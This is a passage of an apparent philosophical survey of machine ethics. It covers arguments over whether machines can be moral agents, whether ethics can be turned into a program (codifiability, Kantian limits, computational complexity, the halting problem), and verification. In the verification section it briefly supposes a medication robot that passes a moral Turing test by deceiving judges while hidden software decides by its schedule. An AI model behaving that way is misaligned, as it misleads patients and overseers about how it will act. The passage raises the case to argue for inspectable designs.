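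The word "only" makes this condition demanding. An engineer with access to the code might explain the robot's whole afternoon without mentioning intentions, and Johnson could say that this is how the robot differs from a nurse. But a neuroscientist may one day explain the nurse's afternoon in terms of brain cells, and few of us would conclude that she had no intentions. If a lower-level explanation doesn't rule out her intentions, Johnson needs some other reason to think that it rules out the robot's.

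Companies provide another reason to doubt that intentions require a humanlike mind. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) accepts that moral agents need intentions but takes intentions to be functional states, as many philosophers do for groups. On this view, a company's intention to close a factory consists in how its decisions, plans and actions fit together. Gudmunsen concludes that many artificial agents already have intentions in this sense. Johnson could accept this and still object, since she also required the intention to come from the agent's own freedom.

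### Keeping the designers in view

Johnson called computers "moral entities", and denied that they are morally neutral, because people build purposes into them. In her example, a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. The mine explodes on its own, but it does so because its designers made it that way and soldiers put it there. In her view, designer, user and device all contribute to what happens, and moral evaluation should cover all three. She thought the same about a program that plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns which methods work best. The designer and the user may not know exactly what the program will do, but she took this to show that they have behaved riskily, not that the program has become an agent in its own right.

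In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) used this idea to argue against Floridi and Sanders, who had claimed that a program counts as a moral agent if we observe it at a suitable level of abstraction.

1. Whether a system looks like an agent depends on which features we track.
2. We choose which features to track to suit a purpose.
3. If our purpose is to decide questions of agency and responsibility, we should keep track of the people who built the system and put it to use.
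4. When we do, the system appears as part of what those people are doing, and not as an independent moral agent.
5. So Floridi and Sanders have not shown that programs are moral agents.

Johnson and Miller are right that the choice of level of abstraction is not neutral. In Floridi and Sanders's hospital example, an observer who also tracked who wrote the program could easily distinguish it from the human.

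The best reply to Johnson and Miller is that their argument would also rule out human agents, since other people shape what humans do too. A nurse has teachers who trained her, managers who set her shifts and a committee that wrote the protocol she follows. They may share responsibility for what she does, but she is still an agent. Johnson and Miller therefore need to explain why a designer's involvement rules out a machine's agency when a teacher's involvement doesn't rule out a nurse's.

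Gudmunsen thinks, unlike Johnson, that artificial moral agents are possible, but he agrees with her that no machine is one yet. He argues that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that existing machines do not meet both conditions. One kind of machine might respond to moral reasons but rely on deference, like a person who does the right thing only because someone trustworthy told them what it was. More generally, he argues that a system is not autonomous enough to be responsible if its designer has settled what it will be like, though he allows that some unusual kinds of design may avoid this problem.

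In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) also used levels of abstraction against Floridi and Sanders, by comparing what a user sees with what a designer sees. They imagined a program that runs on a table of instructions. If the program can't modify the table, the designer can see that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility. If it can rewrite the whole table, it might learn enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but the designer would still bear strong responsibility. Both sides can therefore hold designers responsible without first settling whether their machines are agents.

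### Consciousness

Himma argues that the conditions for moral agency all presuppose consciousness, which is the capacity for inner experience.

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and deliberate about right and wrong.
2. Nothing can do these things without being conscious.
3. So a machine can be a moral agent only if it is conscious.

Himma leaves open whether machines could be conscious, so someone could accept every step of his argument and still expect artificial moral agents, as long as they also expect conscious machines.

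Functionalists usually reply with an argument from the problem of other minds, which Gudmunsen calls the Epistemic Challenge. Nobody can observe another person's experience, yet people can competently identify moral agents without knowing whether those agents are conscious. Functionalists argue that consciousness therefore can't be a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen considers two objections to the Epistemic Challenge. The first is that we do know that other people are conscious. The second is that something can be a condition even if we can't check for it. People could tell gold from brass for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, but having 79 protons was what made it gold all along. Gudmunsen thinks he can answer both objections by restricting the challenge to non-humans, since there is much more doubt about whether animals and machines are conscious. This helps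 more with the first objection than the second, because a condition can be hidden from us in a machine just as it can in a metal. The Epistemic Challenge shows that we don't *recognise* moral agents by checking for consciousness, but an agent might still need to be conscious to be a moral one.

A more direct reply is that deliberation may not require consciousness. A chess program compares thousands of moves and rejects the bad ones, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. If deliberating means comparing options by the reasons for and against them, consciousness seems unnecessary. If it instead means feeling the pull of those reasons, Himma's second premise is true by definition, but he still has to explain why moral agents need to deliberate in that sense.

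Steve Torrance and Amanda Sharkey both appealed to biology. In *Ethics and Consciousness in Artificial Agents* (2008), Torrance described what he called the organic view.

1. Moral agents need a kind of rationality that involves empathy, so they need to be sentient, meaning that they can feel.
2. Sentience probably requires the way in which living things organise and regulate themselves.
3. Computers that run programs do not organise and regulate themselves in this way.
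4. So they are unlikely to be moral agents, however intelligent they become.

Torrance allowed that the organic view may be wrong, but thought machine ethicists should take it seriously. In *Can Robots Be Responsible Moral Agents? And Why Should We Care?*, Sharkey (2017) relied on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of where morality comes from.

1. Human morality depends on caring about others, which grew out of the bodies and brains that mammals evolved for looking after themselves and their young.
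2. Robots have no living bodies and nothing that does the same job.
3. So robots are not responsible moral agents.

The obvious reply to both is that humans may not have become moral in the only possible way. Gudmunsen traces the evolution of moral behaviour through bees, chimpanzees and humans, and treats it as something to imitate. He suggests that artificial organisms, already studied in the field of artificial life, could evolve into moral agents. This would avoid his own objection to designed machines, since nobody would have settled in advance what the organisms cared about. But the suggestion is a long way from a working machine. Sharkey could accept it without giving up much, because an artificial organism that evolved to care about others would be very different from the robots she had in mind.

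### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way but has no conscious experience. Philosophers use zombies to argue about whether consciousness is physical. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses them to ask whether something could be a moral agent without feeling anything. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises, insult people and betray them, but it would never feel guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies, but only in some areas of life, such as deciding who gets a job.

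Her argument fills the gap in Himma's by explaining what feeling is supposed to contribute.

1. A moral agent is responsible for what it does, so it must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being can act for moral reasons only if things matter to it.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents, and moral zombies would not be either.

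Véliz follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move us to act morally unless we also have feelings. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like. Or suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain.

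Véliz also argues that "autonomous" means something much weaker in engineering than in ethics. She considers eight senses of the word, taken from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, and finds that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons bear on moral agency. She objects to Floridi and Sanders's criterion of autonomy on the grounds that tornadoes also operate without human help. This is a little unfair to Floridi and Sanders, who also required an agent to adapt. But she is right that something can act without supervision and still be unable to decide what is worth doing.

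She gives the example of software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't wonder whether this is wrong or decide to find more ethical work, as a person could. Some language models now refuse requests and give moral reasons, so this contrast no longer holds for every program. But a refusal doesn't show that anything matters to the model.

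The strongest reply is that a zombie could respond to the woman's pain in every way we can describe. It would get off her foot, apologise, warn the person behind it and take more care next time, even if moving cost it money. It would stay where it was if she told it that she was joking and didn't mind. Its behaviour depends on how she is, and a functionalist will say that responding to a reason is just this kind of dependence.

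Véliz makes two responses to functionalists. First, we may never build a machine that fully matches human moral judgement. She may be right, but this concerns feasibility, and a functionalist can admit that no such machine exists. Second, and more important to her, if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in court or in a newspaper, but it doesn't show that the functionalist is wrong about what a moral agent is. Designers also need not escape blame, since Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that they stay responsible even if their machines qualify as agents.

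She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy, as evidence that intelligence alone does not lead to moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they are sentient in her sense. If they aren't moral agents, sentience is not enough for moral agency, and they must lack something more specific, such as concern for other people. Their case doesn't show that only sentient beings can have this concern.

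Floridi and Sanders would reject Véliz's first premise, because they think a moral agent need not be responsible. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they point out that parents morally judge what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent is the same as treating them as a proper target of praise or blame. The parents' behaviour is some evidence against her, but she could say that they are teaching a future moral agent and not yet judging one. The two sides agree about what children and programs can do, but disagree about how to use the phrase "moral agent".

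### Voluntary action

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, base their objection on Aristotle's view that an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows what they are doing. They also use his distinction between *poiesis*, making something, and *praxis*, acting. We judge making by the product, whereas acting well makes someone a good person, and its goodness can't be separated from the person who acts.

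1. Moral agents act voluntarily, which includes choosing their goals as well as the means to them.
2. A machine follows an algorithm, so it can choose means but not goals.
3. So a machine can produce good or bad results, but it doesn't act voluntarily and is not a moral agent.

They illustrate this with chess. Winning is a goal outside the player, and it matters only in chess, so someone can be an excellent player and a terrible person. Ethics, by contrast, covers everything a person does. They therefore think it is a mistake to call a machine ethical because it performs well in one domain, like a child calling a favourite doll good.

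A functionalist can use Aristotle against Sison and Redín. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. If a doctor can be a moral agent while taking the goal of medicine for granted, it is hard to see why a medical robot can't. Sison and Redín could give a good answer, because Aristotle also thought that people are partly responsible for their characters, and so for which goals seem good to them. The doctor at some point became the sort of person who wants to heal, and could have become someone else, while no existing care robot has a history like that.

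Sison and Redín's claim that a machine can't depart from its algorithm is less convincing. A learning program always follows its learning rule, but that rule may allow almost everything else about the program to change, including how it ranks its goals. Humans can't depart from the workings of their brains either. Sison and Redín need Gudmunsen's more careful point that if somebody else designed the process by which a machine gets its goals, those goals may not be the machine's own.

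### Müller's dilemma

In a short passage of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller doubts that machine ethics has a consistent idea of its own subject. We can set out the passage as a dilemma.

1. Researchers can mean something weak or something strong when they talk about a machine's having an ethics.
2. The weak versions may require so little, leaving out reflection or even action, that we wouldn't normally say that such a machine has an ethics.
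3. The strong versions require something close to a full moral agent, and there may not currently be any machines like that.
4. So machine ethics is in danger of studying either something that isn't ethics or something that doesn't exist.

The first page of Müller's text is dated 15 April 2020, though a copy went online in August 2025, and he based it on an article he had written for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So when he says that the strong versions may "currently" describe nothing, he is talking about the machines of 2020. The word "currently" also weakens this half of the dilemma, because a research programme can reasonably aim at something that doesn't exist yet, as aviation did before 1903. It matters more whether what the strong versions describe could exist.

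Moor's explicit ethical agent seems designed to escape the dilemma, since it does more than a cash machine without meeting all the requirements for a full agent. Müller describes Moor's four kinds of agent in his next section but doesn't discuss whether the explicit kind resolves his worry.

Two of the critics deny that explicit agents are a stable category between reliable machines and full agents. Sison and Redín think an explicit agent is just a reliable machine, because it follows an algorithm that only happens to contain ethical rules instead of mechanical ones. Véliz thinks explicit agents and full agents are the same thing, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately unless it could feel.

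The Andersons' MedEthEx looks very much like the weak kind of machine that Müller had in mind. It only gives advice, so it doesn't act, and it can't question the principle it has learned, so it doesn't reflect.

But suppose a better medication robot works out for itself how frightened the woman is and how much harm she risks, decides what to do, does it and can say why. When a case goes badly, it looks for the fault in its own principle and changes the principle. This robot acts, and it does something that at least resembles reflection. It escapes the dilemma if a process can count as reflection because of what it does, but not if reflection requires consciousness. So Moor's category is tenable only if functionalists are right about reflection, which is the sort of question he had hoped to leave open.

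Another, easier response is to stop claiming that the machine *has* an ethics. Machine translation can keep its name without anyone proving that a computer understands French. Similarly, "machine ethics" could mean the study of how to get machines to produce and justify good moral decisions. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn uses "artificial morality" for the part of AI that tries to give machines moral capacities, and "machine ethics" for the discipline that examines the philosophical questions this raises. On her definition, machine ethics has a subject even if no artificial moral agent ever exists. But builders who give up the claim that their machines have an ethics can no longer use the word "agent" to suggest anything more than a machine that does a job.

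### Replacing the question

Some philosophers have responded to this dispute by looking for a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two responses to the trouble that computers cause for ordinary ideas of responsibility, rethinking moral agency and rethinking responsibility itself. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) shifts attention to how artificial agents appear to people and affect them. Brey (2014) proposed calling artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network that have moral implications, rather than moral agents. His proposal is close to Johnson's moral entities, though he allowed that some future robots might be capable of moral deliberation.

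Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe went further in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020). They thought the debate between the standard account and functionalism was confused and had no practical effect. They proposed that philosophers stop asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have it, and instead ask how far we *should* include machines in practices where we normally assume everyone is a moral agent. These practices include blaming, trusting and holding people to account.

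Véliz finds this sort of proposal unsatisfying because she thinks we asked the original question for practical reasons. If a machine is a moral agent, presumably we should sue it when it breaks the law, or even send it to prison. If it isn't, someone else has to take responsibility for what it does.

She is right about some practices but not all. Suppose the medication robot gives the woman twice the correct dose. The hospital doesn't need a theory of moral agency to decide who will compensate her, whether to take the robot out of service and who should explain to the family what happened. We already divide responsibility for cars among manufacturers, drivers, mechanics and road authorities without one. Müller gives that example, and asks whether we should perhaps settle how to distribute the risks before we argue about who is responsible. But if the family ask whether it makes sense to resent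 the robot, they want to know whether it is the kind of thing that can wrong someone, and telling them whether a practice of resenting robots would be useful doesn't answer that.

So Behdadi and Munthe do not answer the coherence question. They show that we can do without an answer for most practical purposes, and for the rest they turn it into a version of the desirability question. If we should include robots in none of our moral practices, that would be a reason not to treat them as moral agents, but it would not show that the idea of an artificial moral agent makes no sense. A machine ethicist could accept the proposal and keep building with the coherence question still open.

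### What the dispute turns on

Suppose a nurse has looked after the same ward for twenty years. She was patient with difficult people, admitted her mistakes and once risked her job to report a dangerous doctor. When she dies, her colleagues discover that she was a machine and become convinced that she never felt anything. A functionalist would say that she was a moral agent, whatever she was made of. Véliz would say that nothing ever mattered to her, so she never acted for a moral reason. They agree about everything the nurse did, so observing her for longer would not settle the question. They disagree about whether acting for a reason is a pattern in what someone does or requires that something matter to them.

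Suppose the colleagues discover instead that she did have feelings, but that a company had designed her to love the work and never to want anything else. She would then meet Véliz's requirement of feeling and Himma's of consciousness. But Johnson, Gudmunsen, and Sison and Redín would still doubt that she was a moral agent, because somebody else chose her goals. The dispute depends on two questions: whether a moral agent has to feel, and whether its goals have to be its own. Progress in building conscious machines might settle the first in the machines' favour without settling the second.

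Philosophers are still arguing both sides of whether a machine can be a moral agent. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) return to Floridi's theory more than twenty years after he and Sanders proposed it. Critics have given serious reasons to doubt that the idea of a machine moral agent is coherent, so machine ethics has been critically examined on this question.

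All of these objections apply to the claim that machines can be moral agents in the way that people are. But Susan Leigh Anderson claimed only that a machine can do the right thing and justify it by an acceptable principle, without being responsible for it. Almost everything that Johnson, Himma, and Sison and Redín say about agency is compatible with her claim. The main objection that conflicts with it is Véliz's, that nothing can respond adequately to ethical problems unless it can feel. If she is right, machines without feelings will make bad moral decisions as well as failing to be moral agents, and builders can test whether their decisions are bad.

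## Whether ethics can be turned into a program

We can ask whether a program could make good moral decisions without settling whether the medication robot is a moral agent. Critics have raised three different objections: no one can write moral judgement down as rules, a program could not find the right action in the time it has, and no one could be certain that it would. The third could be true even if the robot decides better than most nurses, so the objections differ a great deal in how much of machine ethics they threaten.

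### Judgement and rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to weapons that choose their own targets, both meant to hold however good sensors and software become. The first applies to any machine that has to exercise moral judgement. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reduces it to three steps.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
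2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors concentrated on the second premise. They relied on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully we draw up a moral code, we will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. They also cited Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles because what counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, it is usually a reason to make a remark that it would amuse people on a hospital ward, but if the remark mocks a confused patient, their amusement makes it worse.

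Even philosophers who believe in principles often think that applying them takes judgement. W. D. Ross held that duties can override one another, and that when they conflict we have to study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which matters more. The Andersons built his idea of duties into MedEthEx, but their program settles conflicts between duties with a rule, where Ross thought a person had to judge.

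The first premise is weaker, and Purves and his co-authors hardly defended it. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer can instead have the machine infer its own principles from many cases, or might one day copy the workings of a human brain in silicon.

Calling ethics "codifiable" can mean either that a program could capture it or that people could state it as principles and apply them. A trained neural network consists of many numbers and fixed instructions for combining them, so it is certainly a program. But nobody wrote those numbers as moral principles or could read them that way. McDowell's argument concerns codes that people can state and apply, so it gives us no reason to think that a network couldn't learn to judge cases well.

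Purves and his co-authors tried to close this gap by drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer has to follow a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. Computers have since learned from examples to recognise faces and speech, which people do without being able to explain how. So the fact that a skill is tacit doesn't by itself prevent a program from acquiring it. Moral skill may be different, but critics now have to say what the difference is.

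Machine ethicists had considered particularism long before 2015. Marcello Guarini, for example, discussed it in the 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The codifiability objection is therefore a serious problem for top-down systems, but builders have a technical answer, which is to make systems that learn from cases.

Learning from cases is an incomplete answer, because a system can still miss something that matters if its examples never included it. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) combines the worry about codifying ethics with one about moral sensitivity, roughly the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. He concludes that machines are unlikely to be fully competent moral agents, but that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller role.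 Allocating hospital appointments fairly might be one such task, whereas deciding how to break bad news would need a great deal of sensitivity. This narrows the aim of machine ethics, much as the Andersons did by keeping to particular domains.

### The right decision without the right reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser based their second objection on the requirement in traditional just war theory that people fight with the right intention. They imagined a racist soldier whose motives are terrible even if he kills only legitimate targets, and a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is completely unmoved by moral considerations. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought that an army of autonomous weapons would be like an army of sociopaths.

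1. There is something wrong with giving life-and-death decisions to anyone who cannot act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have something like a belief about what counts as a reason, or hold a consideration before one's mind.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So there is something wrong with giving machines life-and-death decisions.

The objection also applies to bottom-up design, in which a machine learns from examples. If the third premise is true of a machine that applies a rule, it is also true of one that has learned to match the verdicts of experienced nurses.

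But it leaves largely open whether a machine would decide well. Purves and his co-authors distinguished empirical, practical and moral mistakes. A medication robot might make an empirical mistake by misreading the chart, a practical one by reaching the bed too late, or a moral one by giving the patient's wishes too little weight. They accepted that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. But they also counted it as a moral mistake to do the right thing without acting for the right reason, so a robot that always did the right thing could still be making moral mistakes.

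Philosophical Disquisitions tests this by comparing a human soldier with a machine. The soldier judges well but is slow, and so picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The machine cannot act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell the people wrongly targeted in the extra 15 per cent of cases that the soldier's moral reasons make up for the mistake.

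Purves and his co-authors conceded much of this. They held that the lack of right reasons always counts against such weapons but that other considerations can outweigh it, and they gave landmines as an example. Their objection applies only to a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose whom to kill without acting for any reason, while an ordinary mine doesn't choose at all. Yet the mine that chooses might spare many civilians, and they accepted that this would be a moral improvement.

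So this objection gives no reason to doubt that machines could make good decisions. Its conclusion is about what we should hand over to machines, and its third premise raises the same issue as Véliz's claim that nothing can act for moral reasons unless things matter to it.

### A machine that Kant would forbid

Immanuel Kant's ethics seems at first well suited to programming. In one version of his categorical imperative, we should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that we could will everyone to follow. Suppose the medication robot considers the maxim "I will lie about what a pill is whenever the truth would make a patient refuse it." If everyone did this, patients would stop believing what they were told about pills, and the lie would no longer work. So the maxim fails the test, and a program could perhaps detect the failure as a contradiction.

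Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways to turn ethics into a program. The first deduces actions directly from facts. The second uses nonmonotonic logic, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when given new information, as we stop assuming that a bird can fly once we hear that it is a penguin. The third treats moral deliberation like belief revision, in which we may have to give up old beliefs when we add a new one, so that the whole set stays consistent.

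Ryan Tonkens complained in 2009 that Powers had looked only at how to implement Kant's ethics and never asked whether Kant's ethics permits anyone to build such a machine. White quotes the main passages in *Autonomous Reboot*, a reply to Tonkens.

1. A Kantian moral agent must be both rational and free.
2. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically because its rules determine everything it does. That robot is not free, so it is not a Kantian moral agent.
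3. If they built a free robot instead, it could choose to act immorally, which they do not want.
4. They would also be making a rational and free being to serve their own purposes, and so treating it merely as a means.
5. So nobody can build a Kantian moral agent without violating Kantian ethics.

Tonkens's argument would be just as strong if everyone were a Kantian, so it differs from the more familiar complaint that philosophers have never agreed on an ethical theory to program. He challenged machine ethicists to find a theory that they can implement and that permits them to build the machine, and concluded that they should look beyond Kant. Utilitarianism could meet the second condition fairly easily, since it permits building the machine if the results are good enough.

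The argument is less damaging than it looks, because its second and fourth steps are about different machines. A robot whose rules determine everything it does has no Kantian dignity, so the hospital doesn't wrong it by making it carry pills. Only a free robot could be wronged in that way, and even then its makers might avoid treating it *merely* as a means. People have children partly for company or to have someone take over the farm, and they can still respect those children as ends in themselves.

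Builders who treated a robot like this would have to give it rights, and Tonkens assumed that they would not want to. White accepts this consequence and argues that the right kind of machine would belong to the moral community. He even argues that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous artificial agents. Few machine ethicists would welcome his solution, because they hoped to build obedient care robots, and White's robots would be free to leave their jobs.

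Others gave up the demand for a genuine Kantian agent. Anthony Beavers argued in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics* that the moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that could break it, so we cannot morally want genuine moral robots, only robots that simulate moral behaviour. Sanwoolu holds that Kant's test can still guide the choice of maxims for an AI system that does not meet his standards for moral agency. White objects that approaches like this reduce morality to following rules somebody else supplied. This is right as an interpretation of Kant, but a patient who wants a robot that doesn't lie to her has little reason to mind if it is only following someone else's rules.

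Tonkens's objection therefore applies only to machines that are supposed to be moral agents in Kant's full sense. Neither better programming nor learning from data would answer it, because a network that other people have trained does not give itself the moral law any more than a rule-following robot does. Beavers and Sanwoolu answer it by aiming for less than full Kantian moral agency.

### The cost of finding the best action

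In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that ethical programming cannot *guarantee* good behaviour, for three kinds of reason. Moral principles conflict, so a machine may have no option that satisfies all of them. Any machine has limited time and computing power. And the world is too complicated for a machine to have all the relevant information. The medication robot, for example, may have ten seconds to choose between honesty and kindness, without the information that the woman's sister died of the same illness.

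All three limits apply to learned systems as well as programmed ones. They also apply to nurses, yet we don't conclude that nurses cannot make moral decisions. Brundage's argument is strong against a promise of perfect behaviour but has little force against the claim that a machine could behave well most of the time.

Jakob Stenseke made the point about computing power precise. His doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), includes an analysis of ethics in terms of computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. He first set aside the difficulty of prediction by imagining an oracle that gives the value of any action's result, then asked how often a consequentialist machine would have to consult it.

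To choose a single action from ten, the machine needs to consult the oracle only ten times and pick the best. If it can combine actions, it has to consult the oracle about every combination, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. A sedative and a strong painkiller may each help a patient, but the two together could stop her breathing. With *n* actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check.

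| Possible actions | Combinations to check | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | almost none |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | more than 36,000 years |

If the order of the actions matters, as it usually does in medicine, four actions give 64 plans to check instead of 15.

Computer scientists sort problems like these into complexity classes. One of the most important, NP, contains yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not we can quickly find one. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³. Suppose the robot has exactly 60 minutes and six tasks that take 9, 12, 19, 25, 29 and 33 minutes, and we ask whether some selection of them fills the hour exactly. We can check the solution 12, 19 and 29 by adding three numbers. Finding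 it may mean trying many of the 63 possible selections, and each extra task roughly doubles that number. Nobody has found a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

Finding the best combination of actions is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Without the oracle, the machine must also estimate how likely each outcome is. One standard method is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less probable. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. Stenseke found similar difficulties for machines that follow duties and for machines that learn virtues, and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

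These results describe the worst case for a machine that must find the very best answer. A medication robot with five possible actions has only 31 combinations to consider. In larger problems, a machine can use shortcuts that usually find a good plan. Human nurses face the same combinations and use shortcuts too. Probabilities also become manageable if each event depends on only a few others.

But mathematics can't settle the moral question of how much worse than the best plan a shortcut may be. Someone has to decide that, and the answer may be different for a late breakfast than for a late dose of insulin. Floridi and Sanders faced the same problem when they left people to choose the tolerance for an email filter.

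Despite his results, Stenseke argues in the same thesis that builders should develop moral machines bottom-up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work. His analysis counts as examination because it could lead to a negative answer, and it did for one version of the feasibility question. The claim that good-enough moral machines are feasible survives his analysis.

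### The halting problem

A 2024 argument specifically against bottom-up machines relies on undecidability, a much stronger kind of impossibility than NP-hardness. An NP-hard problem may take too long to solve, but no program can give the right answer in every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs.

Alan Turing found the most famous example in 1936. Some programs stop and some run for ever. Suppose a program H could always report correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if run on its own text. If H reports "stops", D runs for ever, and if H reports "runs for ever", D stops.

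Now we run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D runs for ever. If H reports that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The 2024 argument applies this to explicit ethical machines that have inferred their principles from examples. It treats a moral problem as a question for an algorithm and illustrates this with a military drone.

1. A machine reaches a moral decision by running a computation, and it decides only if the computation stops.
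2. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computation will stop.
3. So we cannot be certain that a machine's moral deliberation will ever end.
4. So these machines cannot reason morally as people do, and they are not moral agents.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Turing showed that no single method can tell, for *every* program, whether it will stop, but a designer needs to know this about only one program. A program that counts to ten stops. MedEthEx compares three scores with fixed limits, so it always stops too. A typical neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of steps however hard the question is. Even a program that might run for ever can have a time limit, as Michael Anderson suggested, and a drone's designers could make it hold its fire whenever time ran out.

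A time limit ensures that the machine stops computing, but if it then does nothing, that may be the wrong decision. If a drone has four seconds to intercept a missile, people could die if it holds its fire. We still need to know how good a decision the machine can reach before the deadline, and we can't learn that from Turing's theorem.

The comparison with people is also a problem for the argument. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to us too, so it cannot show that machines lack something we have. If human reasoning is not computation, we may really differ from machines, but that claim needs separate support. People do sometimes agonise without reaching a conclusion, usually until something interrupts them, such as a deadline or the patient's own decision.

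The halting problem therefore does not stop programs from doing bounded tasks, and nearly everything that machine ethicists have tried to build does only such tasks. But it does limit what people can check about programs. In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to show that no method can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a property that only some programs have, such as never deceiving a patient. People who want to be sure of a machine's behaviour need to design the machine so that they can check it.

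### Passing a test or proving a design

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that machine ethicists should stop using the moral Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person, and verify machines instead. Allen, Varner and Zinser had already admitted some of the test's faults, but Arnold and Scheutz thought the underlying problem was imitation.

They gave three main reasons. A machine can pass by deceiving the judges. It can give acceptable answers while reasoning badly, or without doing anything we would call reasoning. And it can match people while behaving worse than it could have, which matters if it can detect things that people miss. Suppose the medication robot has learned to talk about dignity as movingly as any nurse, but a separate part of its software determines when to insist on a pill, based on how far behind schedule the robot is. Judges who read its conversations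 would learn nothing about how it will treat the next patient. The version of the test that compares actions would do better, but only for the kinds of situation the judges had seen.

Arnold and Scheutz used "verification" to mean designing a machine whose reasoning is open to inspection, so that its designers can establish in advance how it will behave and take responsibility for it. MedEthEx is simple enough to show what this could involve. Its three scores can each take five values, so a hospital could check its advice for all 125 possible inputs in an afternoon.

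Arnold and Scheutz's proposal is refinement, because it assumes there will be moral machines to assess. But it also weakens the founders' case that machine ethics is feasible. If they are right, passing the moral Turing test would not show that a machine could make moral decisions reliably, and the founders had no other general test.

We always verify a program against a description of what it should do, and in ethics people disagree about that description. We can prove that MedEthEx follows its rule in all 125 cases, but this doesn't show that the rule is right or that a nurse has scored the patient correctly.

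Systems that have learned from data are also much harder to verify. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale picture of a patient's face, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to check one by one. Engineers can prove some things about some networks without trying every input, but they don't know how to state "responds properly to distress" precisely enough to prove it.

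Builders answer the objection that nobody can write moral judgement down by having machines learn from cases, but this makes the machines harder to verify, because nobody has written down what they are doing. Some might try to combine learning with written rules, using a network to recognise fear and confusion and a short, verified rule to decide how to respond. The hospital could then prove that the robot will never override a refusal it recognises as fully autonomous, but not that it will recognise such a refusal.

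## Whether moral machines should be built

Suppose engineers solve the problems of rules, computing power and verification, and a hospital can buy a medication robot that decides as well as a good nurse. The hospital still has to decide whether it wants one. The founders of machine ethics wrote less about this question than about whether such a machine was possible. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined whether the founders' reasons for building moral machines were good.

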